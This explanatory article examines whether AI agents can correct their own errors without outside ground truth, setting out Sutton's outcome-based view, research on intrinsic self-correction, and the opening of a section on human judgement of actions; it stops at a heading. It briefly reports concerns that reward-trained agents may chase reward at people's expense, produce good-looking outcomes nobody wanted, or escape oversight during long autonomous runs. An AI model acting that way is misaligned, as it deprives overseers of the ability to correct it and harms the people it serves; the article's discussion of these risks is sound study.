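# Can AI agents correct themselves without external ground truth? The role of feedback from the environment

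## What self-correction is and where its feedback can come from

In self-correction, an AI system finds and fixes an error in its own work without being told the right answer. Researchers study it mainly in language models and the agents built from them. Companies now give these agents jobs that run for days, too long for a person to check every step, so it matters whether an agent can catch its mistakes by reviewing its work or has to see the results of its actions. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they use the term for several different things.

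### Models, agents and rewards

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It learns during training, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network affect each other. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or an ordering system, to pursue a goal over many steps. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets information from. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two interact in a cycle. The agent chooses an action based on its goal and the record of everything so far, the environment returns an observation, such as a web page or a tool's reply, and this step is added to the record before the agent chooses again. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from the goal and the record.

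In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number as a reward, and the training program shifts the system's weights towards whatever earned a higher number. People can supply the number by rating outputs, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The number can also come from a program, a proof checker or an answer key that determines whether an output is correct, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a scheme in which a checking function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

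An agent that orders stock for a shop, for example, reads the sales records each morning, places orders with suppliers and leaves itself notes. It can recheck its sums immediately, but it has to wait until the next day to learn whether the delivery came. It learns only weeks later that a restaurant has stopped buying from the shop after a run of short deliveries.

Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in charge of a small office shop, where it decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Anthropic later reported that the shop lost money over time. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) presents a 90-day simulation of a produce wholesaler, built around delays between decisions and their consequences. In the simulator, three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce the volume that restaurants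 and caterers order by two-thirds. The sales log does not record walk-in shoppers who find an empty shelf.

### First attempt, feedback, revision

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement that uses the feedback. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) puts the same scheme into symbols. A model turns a task *x* into a first output *ŷ*, a critic uses both to produce feedback *c*, and a reviser uses all three to produce a new output. One model can do all three steps. For example, the shop agent drafts an order for 400 lettuces, notices that the shop sells about 40 a week, and changes the order to 40.

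The argument is mostly about the middle stage, feedback. Self-correction rests on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. If that is false, the reviser has nothing useful to work with. Kamoi and colleagues' survey found that feedback is the bottleneck.

Recent evidence suggests that the last stage is a smaller obstacle, at least for strong models. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to revise texts until they met rules such as an exact word count. After every attempt, a program listed all the remaining violations, so the feedback was complete and correct by construction. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied every rule in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the weakest model, the small Qwen3 1.7B, in 17.4%. Weak first drafts do not explain such gaps. When several of the smaller models revised identical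 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still finished between 42.5 and 77.1 percentage points ahead of the others.

Good feedback is probably necessary for reliable correction, but it is not always enough. Weak models can fail to correct a word count even with perfect feedback, and a word count is easy to fix. Changing how one runs a shop is harder. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested often wrote down a relevant diagnosis but did not change their purchases in time.

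### Where the feedback can come from

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" for correction in which the model has only its own output and judgement to rely on. External feedback is information about the work that comes from outside the model. Definitions of "self-correction" vary, with *CyberCorrect* (2026) reserving the term for repair without external feedback and Kamoi and colleagues also counting repair with the help of tools and documents. The line between internal and external is rough, because external sources differ a lot in how much they depend on the model and in what they have access to.

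The least independent source of feedback is the model's rereading of its own work. This takes seconds, and the shop agent can use it to discover that it multiplied by the wrong pack size or that its order contradicts the forecast in its notes. Rereading won't reveal that the supplier changed the pack size yesterday if that news hasn't reached the agent. The model may also judge its own work too favourably. According to *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* in Communications of the ACM, a team that included Liangming Pan tested six models and found that all of them favoured their own output, and that the bias grew with each round of revision.

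A second copy of the model can reply nearly as fast, and so can a different model. Starting without the first draft's reasoning may help the copy, but it has the same weights, so it is likely to share any misconception the first model got from training. A different model may have different blind spots. Huang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both class another model's comments as external feedback. This definition is reasonable but can mislead, because a second model that reads the same sales records has learned nothing more about the customers than the first.

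Retrieved documents bring in new facts within seconds. The agent can look up the supplier's current price list and find that its draft used last month's prices. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, describes the main use of such sources as factual criticism backed by evidence. But they can only supply facts that a person or system has recorded. When shelves are empty, an accurate sales log shows few sales and doesn't record what customers wanted to buy. An agent that treats the log as a measure of demand may respond by ordering even less.

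Programs can give feedback on a specific piece of work. A compiler returns error messages for faulty code, an ordering system can reject an order that exceeds the shop's available cash, and a simulator can project the next week under stated assumptions. These are quick checks, meaning tests, simulators, scores or judges that give a result now in place of a later outcome. Many take seconds, though a large simulation can take hours. The result is independent of the model's opinion of its work, but it depends on what the programmers thought to test.

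People can supply information that isn't in any record. The manager may know that the restaurant on the corner is about to close for repairs, or that the owner would rather lose some profit than a loyal customer. Pan and colleagues name two drawbacks of human feedback: the labour costs money, and people cannot answer instantly. In a shop, an answer takes minutes at best and often a day. Another limit is that a manager who reviews the order before it goes out is forecasting, just as the agent is. An overseer who judges an action in advance can rate it only by its expected consequences.

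The last source is outcome feedback, which is what the environment later shows about the effects of the action, such as whether the lorry arrives tomorrow or whether the restaurant orders less over the following weeks. Because outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion, they can expose an error that the model, its tools and its manager all share. However, they can be hard to interpret. By the time the restaurant's orders fall, the agent has placed dozens more orders of its own and must work out which of them caused the fall, a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. The restaurant may also have left for unrelated reasons. And the agent sees only the outcomes of what it actually does, so if it never stocks mangoes, it never finds out whether they would have sold.

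Independence and delay tend to rise together along this range, but only loosely. A refused payment is an outcome, and it takes a second.

### Three things that people call "ground truth"

Ground truth is the fact that decides whether an answer or action was right, regardless of who judges it. Writers on self-correction use the term in at least three senses, so a claim that models "need ground truth" can be plausible in one sense and wrong in another.

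In experiments, external ground truth is often an answer key. Huang and colleagues found that some early reports of successful self-correction had used the key to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. When they removed the key, the improvement disappeared. A model in real use has no such key, and a user who already had the right answers would have little reason to ask. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* describes answer keys and test cases as research that someone does beforehand so that checking is quick later. That works for a competition problem with a known solution, but nobody can prepare a key for tomorrow's stock order.

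Elsewhere the phrase means a check that can be run immediately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "ground-truth verification" for unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code), proof checkers and database lookups. In formal mathematics, passing the check is practically the same as being correct, since a proof that the checker accepts is a proof of the statement it was given. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong because the tests missed a case. The guide gives this as the only way verifiable rewards fail, but it is a large exception wherever good tests are hard to write. For example, the shop agent's order can be within budget, correctly addressed and consistent with the forecast, and the shop can still lose the restaurant as a customer.

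The remaining use of "ground truth" is for what later happens in the world. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term this way when it contrasts intrinsic self-correction with "ground truth environment feedback". For many actions, only the outcome can finally show whether they were right, and it can be slow to arrive. Wei gives the example of a novel diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to verify. Even then, an observed outcome is evidence about the ground truth and may not be all of it. The shop's books at the end of the quarter show how the agent's orders turned out, but not how different orders would have done.

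### An answer, a course of action, or the model itself

What the agent is correcting also matters. The simplest case is a single answer, as when the shop agent rewrites its order before sending it and nothing outside the agent has changed in the meantime. Much of the early research on self-correction studies this case, often using school mathematics problems as the test.

Correction within a long task is different because some of the mistakes have already had effects. Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure, and self-recovery as the agent resolving that error through its own later reasoning and actions, without additional outside help. In one case, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened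 the airline's page to resume the search. Across computer and web tasks, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, and in 172 of those recoveries the agent showed no sign of noticing the mistake.

The agents had no human help, but their environment gave them feedback as they worked, so that figure does not support intrinsic self-correction. The shop agent is in a worse position because feedback on some of its mistakes takes weeks to arrive. It cannot reverse last week's delivery, but it can change the next order. To do so for the right reason, it has to remember what it learned. Every morning in Bansal and colleagues' simulation begins as a fresh conversation, so a lesson from the previous week carries over only if the agent wrote it in its notes or can recover it from the records.

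Training goes further and changes the model's weights. If a developer rewards the shop agent for its profit over many simulated quarters, the resulting model may protect its regular customers from the first morning in a new shop, without a note to remind it. A mistaken reward can therefore do more damage than a mistaken review of one order, because it can teach the model a habit that carries into every later job. So evidence that a model can usefully reread an answer does not show that it can safely train on its own verdicts.

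### The three views

One view is that self-correction requires feedback from outcomes. Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) argues that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Those who hold this view take verifying knowledge about actions to mean seeing what the actions brought about. Others hold that a model can correct much of its work from what it already knows, because checking a solution is far easier than producing one for many tasks, a point Wei makes. A third group holds that people must judge actions before the outcomes arrive. David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP (2025) a way of training agents that rewards only plans that people understand and consider good.

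## The view that an agent needs outcomes from its environment

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, has defended versions of this view since at least 2001. Any system that contains a lot of knowledge will have some of it wrong, and in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) asked whether people or the machine should be responsible for keeping it correct. At the time it was usually people, because fixing the knowledge by hand was easier. He thought relying on people limited the size of AI systems to what a few programmers could hold in their heads.

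### The verification principle

Sutton's answer was the verification principle, that a system's knowledge is limited by its own ability to check it. He illustrated this with game programs. Many early chess programs relied on programmers' advice about which moves suited which positions. As programmers added more advice, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and the programs became brittle. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, instead searched through possible continuations and scored the positions they led to, so it could judge a move without being told whether it was good.

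Deep Blue could check its moves but not the scoring function it used to judge positions. It couldn't search to the end of the game, so it stopped partway and applied this function, which people had tuned. If the function overrated some kind of position, Deep Blue could not detect the error. The backgammon program TD-Gammon could assess and improve its own scoring function. Both programs had the rules of their game built in, so neither had to learn what a move would do. Outside games, the effects of actions are a large part of what an agent needs to know. Sutton's examples are whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there, and how long the drive to work will take.

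Databases of facts that people enter by hand do worst by this standard. One example is CYC, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge. Such a database may contain the statement "Birds have wings", but it has no way of checking it. If someone had entered "birds have wheels", only a person could have caught the mistake.

Giving the system a body does not fix this by itself. In an untitled note, Sutton (2001) described a robot that recognises something as a doorway and then can't get through it. Unless the robot registers the failure and uses it to correct its recogniser, it will keep making the same mistake. Similarly, a robot can test whether something is a chair by trying to sit on it. If it can measure whether it managed to sit, it can improve its sense of what is "sittable" without anyone labelling chairs.

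A machine can test a belief only if the belief specifies what would count against it. In a note from March 2000, Sutton suggested that much of our knowledge consists of predictions that depend on the agent's state, the policy it follows, and the event that settles the prediction. One such prediction is that if you go to the street corner, a bus will come to take you home within an hour. The agent can check this by going to the corner and waiting until the bus comes or the hour is up, and nobody has to interpret the result. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (2019) describes a growing body of research, called "predictive knowledge", on representing the world through such predictions.

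For example, the shop agent could believe that if it delivers every order in full, the restaurant will still be a customer at the end of the quarter. A machine can test that belief, but the test takes a quarter.

### Long streams and grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, one of the researchers behind the Go program AlphaGo, turned these ideas into a proposal for building agents. They argue that human data can make a system competent at many things but cannot contain discoveries that people have not made yet. They want agents to learn mainly from data that the agents generate by acting.

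The first change Silver and Sutton propose is to replace short episodes with a long stream. A typical chatbot carries little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. They want an agent's experience to continue for months or years, as an animal's does, for two main reasons. First, many goals, such as better health or a new material, take that long to reach, and a step towards them may bring no immediate benefit or even do some harm at first. An agent whose reward stops at the end of the conversation has no reason to take such a step. Second, such an agent can't learn that an apparently good step was bad. For the shop agent, sending 10% less than the restaurant ordered looks like a saving that day, but the loss shows up only in a record long enough to include the restaurant's response.

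Their other reason is that the world changes. Equipment breaks and customers' habits shift, so an agent that was right when its training ended can become wrong later. An agent in a long stream has a chance to notice these changes.

The second change concerns rewards. Developers often train models on what Silver and Sutton call human prejudgement, where an expert judges an action before seeing its consequences, such as by approving a cake recipe without tasting the cake. Silver and Sutton think this limits the agent, because it cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor's on exam results. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating the cake and reporting that it was tasty.

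Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without contact with the world will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent that had learned only from people's reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. This history shows that somebody has to observe the world, but it is weaker evidence that each reasoner has to collect its own observations. Kepler, for example, worked out that planets move in ellipses from measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made.

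Designers who use grounded rewards must also choose which signal to reward. An agent that runs a shop and maximises this week's profit may ruin the shop. Silver and Sutton suggest a separate network that combines signals from the environment according to the user's goal, and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and accept that the method guarantees nothing. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that agents built this way would pursue their reward at people's expense. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long autonomous operation gives people fewer chances to intervene, but they hope that the time needed for real-world trials will slow AI self-improvement.

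### Discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention

Sutton made a related argument about generative AI in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded speech from 2026. Generative AI systems learn to produce text or images like the examples they have seen. Sutton retold an old joke about a reviewer who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this fairly describes generative AI, because its output is good when it stays close to its sources and novel when it departs from them by chance.

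On his account, a system makes discoveries by producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that worked. Evolution, the scientific method, and reinforcement learning all work this way. A generative model already produces variations, because its output is partly random. But it has no way to evaluate that output while it is running, so it has no basis for choosing which new ideas to keep.

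Sutton accepts several kinds of evaluation, none of which requires waiting months for an outcome in the world. A person who picks the best of several generated pictures is doing the evaluation, although Sutton thinks full autonomy requires a goal that the system itself has access to. The goal can be checkmate or a finished proof. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that a successful program run and a high reward in a simulated environment also count. These goals fit the systems that Sutton credits with real discoveries, including AlphaProof in mathematics, Claude Code in programming and a program that drives simulated racing cars.

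Sutton concedes a lot when he says that some language models have additions that take them beyond imitation, because his criticism is aimed at models that only imitate. An agent that writes code, runs it and keeps the version that passes its tests has all three steps. The argument still applies to the same agent when it decides how to treat a customer and has nothing to run.

### The argument in steps

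Taken together, these texts support the following argument:

1. An agent that acts in the world will have some false beliefs about what its actions lead to, and some of its true beliefs will become false as the world changes.
2. To correct these beliefs without people, the agent needs tests that a false belief can fail.
3. The agent's unaided opinion is a poor test, because it comes from the same knowledge that may be wrong. A person's forecast is no better if the person shares the mistake.
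4. Outside games and mathematics, the agent usually cannot calculate the effects of an action from known rules, so the test has to be an observation of what happens.
5. Many important effects take weeks or years to appear, and simulators and early signs are too unreliable to replace them.
6. Therefore an agent can keep its knowledge correct only if it acts, sees what follows over long periods, and revises its beliefs.

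The first three steps support only a weak form of the view, that an agent needs some check that is independent of the model's opinion. An argument from information theory, that a model cannot learn anything new about the world just by processing its own outputs, also supports this weak form. The strong form, that the check must be real outcomes over time, also needs steps 4 and 5.

Sutton supports the weak form in his 2001 notes, where he accepts a search through chess moves as verification, and again in his 2026 speech. Silver and Sutton's paper is harder to classify. Its emphasis on years of experience suggests the strong form. But they also count AlphaProof's work with a formal proving system as experience, and they would let measurements from a materials simulator serve as a grounded reward, so they can't consistently require outcomes to come from the real world.

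The best support for the strong form comes from two interviews. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that large language models have "no ground truth". He meant that they learn what a person would say, and nothing in that setup determines what is right to say. Patel replied that one can ask a model what it expects a user to say next. Sutton answered that the model would not change if the user then said something else. That is a reasonable complaint about a model whose weights stay fixed after training, but it is too sweeping for agents. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied often changed course mid-task when something unexpected happened. Silver and Sutton's own definition of reinforcement learning includes such adaptation, whether or not the weights change.

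The other interview is Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from 2026, the year the two founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. In it, Sutton called training on synthetic data, meaning examples that a program generates, "a big mistake". His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent, not least because it contains many other agents, and Sutton said that "any simulation of it is microscopic". Everything an agent believes about the world is therefore a rough approximation, so the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

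### Does verification require waiting?

The verification principle alone does not imply the strong form. Deep Blue's search, Sutton's own example of successful verification, is a calculation inside the machine. It works because the rules of chess determine where each move leads. Sutton also told Patel that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the empirical world responds. So the need for observation comes from step 4, and it applies only where the agent doesn't know the rules.

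Observing the world also doesn't always require a long wait. A robot finds out in a second whether it can sit on something. For beliefs about slow effects, the strong form depends on step 5, the claim that nothing quicker is good enough. The big world hypothesis doesn't establish this. It implies that every simulator leaves out most of the world, but so does every map, and people still find their way with maps. A simulator is good enough if its errors don't affect the decision at hand, which varies from case to case.

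Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers at Sequoia Capital, raised a good counterexample. She said that some newer self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulation and then adjust them for real roads. Javed answered that engineers must have found and fixed the gaps between the simulator and the road, so feedback from the real world was coming in through people. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and keep correcting them from experience. His reply is a good one, but it shows only that real outcomes have to enter the process somewhere, which is weaker than the strong form's claim that every agent has to wait for the outcomes of its own actions.

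Sutton's own field has a method for learning before the final outcome arrives. Patel asked him how an agent could learn from a start-up that might pay off only after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon. The agent learns a value function *V*, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from a given state. After each step from a state *s* to a new state *s′*, it computes an error:

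*δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)*

*r* is any reward received on the way, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If *δ* is positive, things now look better than the agent expected, and the training program strengthens the action that led there. The founder of the start-up can therefore learn from signing a first customer without waiting ten years. Likewise, if the restaurant complains about a short delivery, the shop agent can lower its estimate of future profit the same day and learn from the drop weeks before it loses any orders.

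This works only if *V*, which is itself an estimate of long-run outcomes, is roughly right. Early signs are informative only if someone has seen the late outcomes that follow them. TD-Gammon could correct its estimates because backgammon games end quickly and a program can play a great many of them, but nobody can run the same start-up thousands of times. If the shop agent has never seen a customer leave after a complaint, its value function may treat complaints as harmless, and the agent will then learn the wrong lesson very quickly.

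An agent can also learn from outcomes that others have observed. From other shops' records, it could learn that restaurants tend to leave after repeated short deliveries. In the interview with Patel, Sutton answers that a worker becomes useful by learning what particular clients like, which can differ from what people like on average. The agent can't learn from other shops' records how much this restaurant's owner will put up with. According to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), Sutton gave a harder example at a conference in July 2026 of a question that an agent's model of the world should be able to answer: "If I take this job, will I be happy?" Other people's experience can improve the guess, but the person who takes the job may not know the answer for a year.

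## The view that a model can correct itself from what it already knows

An agent can catch some mistakes right away by rereading its work, such as a wrong pack size. People who think that models can correct themselves go further and dispute that the agent's own opinion is a poor test. They think the model often has the right knowledge but used it badly the first time, so a second look can help.

This view draws on several lines of research, and most of the researchers defend only part of it. No one advocates for it the way Sutton does for the other view.

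### Checking is often easier than producing

Solving a sudoku can take half an hour because you have to try many candidates against the rules, but you can check a finished grid quickly by looking for a repeated digit in each row, column and box. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification. An agent that checks more reliably than it solves can propose a grid, spot a repeated digit and try again, without seeing the solution.

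Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. According to Wei, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. His most extreme example is a new diet, which takes years to verify. A model can't determine whether such a diet works by rereading its own proposal, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

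Wei's main claim, the "verifier's law", is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A program or an answer key can do the verifying, so the law does not imply that a model can verify its own work well.

Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* that evaluating text is simpler for language models, even quite small ones, than generating it. For example, writing a mystery with an unpredictable ending is harder than answering yes or no when asked whether a given story is one.

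A yes-or-no question is also easier to get right by luck. If a tenth of the answers that a checker sees are wrong, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore count only the accuracy beyond what a constant answer would achieve:

*usefulness = accuracy − max(α, 1 − α)*

Here *α* is the share of wrong answers among those the checker sees.

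Davidson and colleagues also separate three kinds of gap between producing an answer and checking it. The computational gap comes from the structure of the problem, as in sudoku. The factual gap is the difference between recalling and recognising. A model might confirm that Paris is the capital of France and still fail to name the capital when asked. The aesthetic gap is why people can admire Shakespeare without being able to write like him. The computational gap is the most useful for self-correction because a sudoku contains everything needed to check it, whereas a model that confirms a fact about Paris relies on the same training that produced its answer.

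A model can even recognise correct answers that it has almost no chance of producing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) contains a proof of this for a model that scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it:

*r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]*

An answer's score is *β* ln(*π(y|x)*/*π₀(y|x)*), where *π₀(y|x)* is the probability of answer *y* to question *x* before training, *π(y|x)* is the probability afterwards, and *β* sets the scale. Suppose training triples a model's one-in-a-billion chance of giving a correct answer. The wrong answers stay almost exactly as likely as before, so they score about zero, while the correct answer scores *β* ln 3. The model can now tell them apart perfectly, but it will still almost never produce the correct one. The paper's example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once,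 which is much harder than checking a proposed trip. The proof shows that such a checker can exist, but not that any particular model is one, and the researchers had to train their models to check the trips.

### A first answer does not use everything the model knows

Huang and colleagues object to self-correction by asking why a model that can work out the right answer didn't give it the first time. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, reply that models sometimes answer wrongly even when they have the right knowledge, so a first attempt understates what they can do. When a model reviews its answer, the review becomes part of the input for its next answer, which therefore rests on more reasoning than the first.

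Liu and colleagues attach conditions to this claim. The model should choose its words with little randomness, and it should give its reasons before its verdict, because otherwise it may just be justifying a guess. The request to check the answer must also be neutral. In their example, a model correctly answers that you can find a snake in tall grass in a field. It switches to a tropical forest when the user tells it to find problems with this answer, but stays with the field when the user asks it to verify the answer.

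*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model may get a fact wrong. Either it never stored the fact (an empty shelf), or it stored the fact but cannot retrieve it (a lost key). The paper counts a fact as stored if the model can complete it in at least one context close to the original text, and as known only if the model can answer every version of the question, including the reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The paper compares this to having a name on the tip of your tongue, which a little more effort can bring back.

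Thinking for longer can help a model recall a fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the wrong person when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly answers Birendra if it first lists the earlier kings. Recalling related facts seems to make the missing one easier to recall. Some of the benefit doesn't depend on what the model writes, since even repeating "Let me think" helps, apparently because the extra words give the network more computation. However, a model that invents some of the related facts is more likely to end up with a wrong answer.

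This is good evidence that first answers leave knowledge unused, but it is weaker evidence for self-correction. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured whether a correct answer appeared anywhere among many attempts, using a grader that had the right answers. A model correcting itself has to pick the correct attempt without them. Further thinking may also fail to recover some knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a calculation on the model's internal state ranks answers more accurately than any score based on its outputs. In extreme cases, the model practically never produces an answer that it internally ranks as correct, however often researchers ask.

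### Contradictions reveal errors

Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. It should then have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gave 40%, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, and you could have known this before the first match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this example to explain how people might find mistakes in models whose decisions they can't judge directly.

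The method needs two relations such that if *P* holds between some questions, *Q* must hold between their true answers. If a model's answers to such questions break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong. In chess, rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning, so a program's evaluation shouldn't change either. In a bail hearing, a longer criminal record shouldn't turn a refusal into an approval.

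I find no better reply to the demand for outcomes than this one, because forecasts are exactly the beliefs that seem to require waiting.

If a shop agent expects the restaurant to order 10 crates a week but only 30 crates over the next four weeks, it can detect the mistake without waiting for the orders. It can't tell from the contradiction which number is wrong, so it still has to recheck the reasoning behind each. Fluri and colleagues designed their checks for people to run on models, but a model could run many of them on itself.

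They also warn that a model can pass every check and still be wrong. If the shop agent estimates demand from a sales log that misses unmet demand, its weekly, monthly and quarterly forecasts will agree with each other but all be too low.

The same problem affects the simplest consistency check, which is to ask the same question several times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in substance, every time. Such errors pass the check, and training that rewards a model's most frequent answer could also reinforce them. Tan and colleagues found that different models often don't share these errors, so a second model can help catch them. But they suggest that one possible cause is common misconceptions in the training data, which a second model may have learned too.

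### Self-correction as a skill that training can instil

Simply asking models to review their answers often gave disappointing results, perhaps only because nobody had taught them how. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that self-correction "should be possible" because models often have the knowledge they need but fail to use it. For instance, a strong model can often fill in part of a proof when given the rest, even if it can't write the whole proof from scratch.

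"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" presents SCoRe, a method that uses an answer checker during training but not afterwards. In one example, a model trained this way is asked for the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. The model reduced this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 and then wrongly gave the remainder as 1. After a prompt that there might be an error, it replaced the 8 with its own remainder, 1, and got 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which correctly leaves 3.

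Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also tried to train this ability in *Recursive Introspection*, though earlier work had suggested it might be unattainable. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests whether a model lacks the knowledge to correct an error or fails to use it, by putting the same error into the model's own answer and into a message from the user. If the model corrects the user's error but not its own, it must have the knowledge. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) makes the broader claim that models trained to judge their own solutions also get better at judging other models' solutions and at catching mistakes while they reason.

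The most ambitious version comes from Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They start from the fact that people can find flaws in a proof without having a correct proof to compare it with. Their model initially tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. So they trained it to write a proof followed by a critique of that proof, and rewarded both. For output in the required format, the reward is:

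*R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (critique score)*

The critique score depends on how close the model's mark for its proof is to the checker's mark, and on whether the flaws the model lists are real. A model that calls a worthless proof perfect scores 0, while one that critiques the same proof honestly can score up to 0.24. The model scores highest by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

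These methods rely on external feedback during training. Kumar and colleagues needed an answer key. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians mark the first proofs and critiques, although automated marking fully replaced them in the last two rounds. The researchers hope that the model's skill at self-correction carries over to problems for which nobody has the answer. This seems plausible for proofs, where a valid step looks much the same from one problem to the next. It seems less plausible for the shop, because training an agent to recognise orders that will drive customers away requires knowing which past orders did.

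### Agents that assess their own learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that to keep improving, an agent must assess and adjust how it learns as well as correct single answers. They call this ability intrinsic metacognitive learning. They compare such an agent to an athlete taking up a new sport, who considers which existing strengths will carry over, plans drills, and changes the plan if practice isn't working. These steps correspond to the three parts of their framework: knowing one's own abilities, planning what and how to learn, and evaluating the results.

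In most current systems, people fix these decisions in advance. Liu and van der Schaar think this fails when the agent meets new kinds of task, or when it outgrows a training scheme designed for a weaker agent. The shop agent might instead notice that its forecasts are worst before public holidays and decide to study those weeks separately. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, already tracks its skills and chooses what to learn next, but its method of learning never changes.

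"Intrinsic" here means that the agent controls its learning. The agent can still use outside information, like the athlete in the example, who counts successful passes and knows when to ask a coach. So the position is compatible with Sutton's demand for outcomes and doesn't support the claim that a model can do without them. Liu and van der Schaar also propose that people and agents share the work of running the agents' learning, since an agent alone could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They propose that agents explore by trial and error only in contained environments until reliable monitoring exists.

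### Where the view is strongest and weakest

The view is strongest for questions that reasoning alone can settle, such as whether a proof is valid or whether an order's total is correct. The model already has all the information it needs to answer them. A flaw in a proof is a step that doesn't follow, and a model can find it by rereading the proof, trying another approach or reaching a contradiction. Repeated checks can make up for an unreliable checker if each check has some chance of catching the flaw.

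This view is weakest for facts the model has never seen. If a shop's agent has never seen the supplier's new prices, it has no knowledge of them to retrieve. Davidson and colleagues found that with too little data about a fact, a model can neither produce it nor verify it. Calderon and colleagues' more encouraging results concern facts from Wikipedia that don't change over time, which excludes much of what a shop needs to know.

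Even learning the new fact may not be enough for a model to correct itself. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but often still accepted the old one as correct, because the training had not ruled it out. A shop agent in this state could approve one order at last month's price and another at today's, and it could not tell from rereading them which price the supplier will charge.

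## The view that people must judge actions before the outcomes are known

Some AI safety researchers agree with Sutton that outcomes would teach an agent a lot, but they don't want its training to depend on outcomes. For many important decisions, the outcome arrives too late to help. And an agent that learns to bring about good-looking outcomes may do so in ways that nobody wanted. They would rather train the agent on a person's judgement of each action, made in advance and based on the consequences the person expects.

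### When the outcome comes too late

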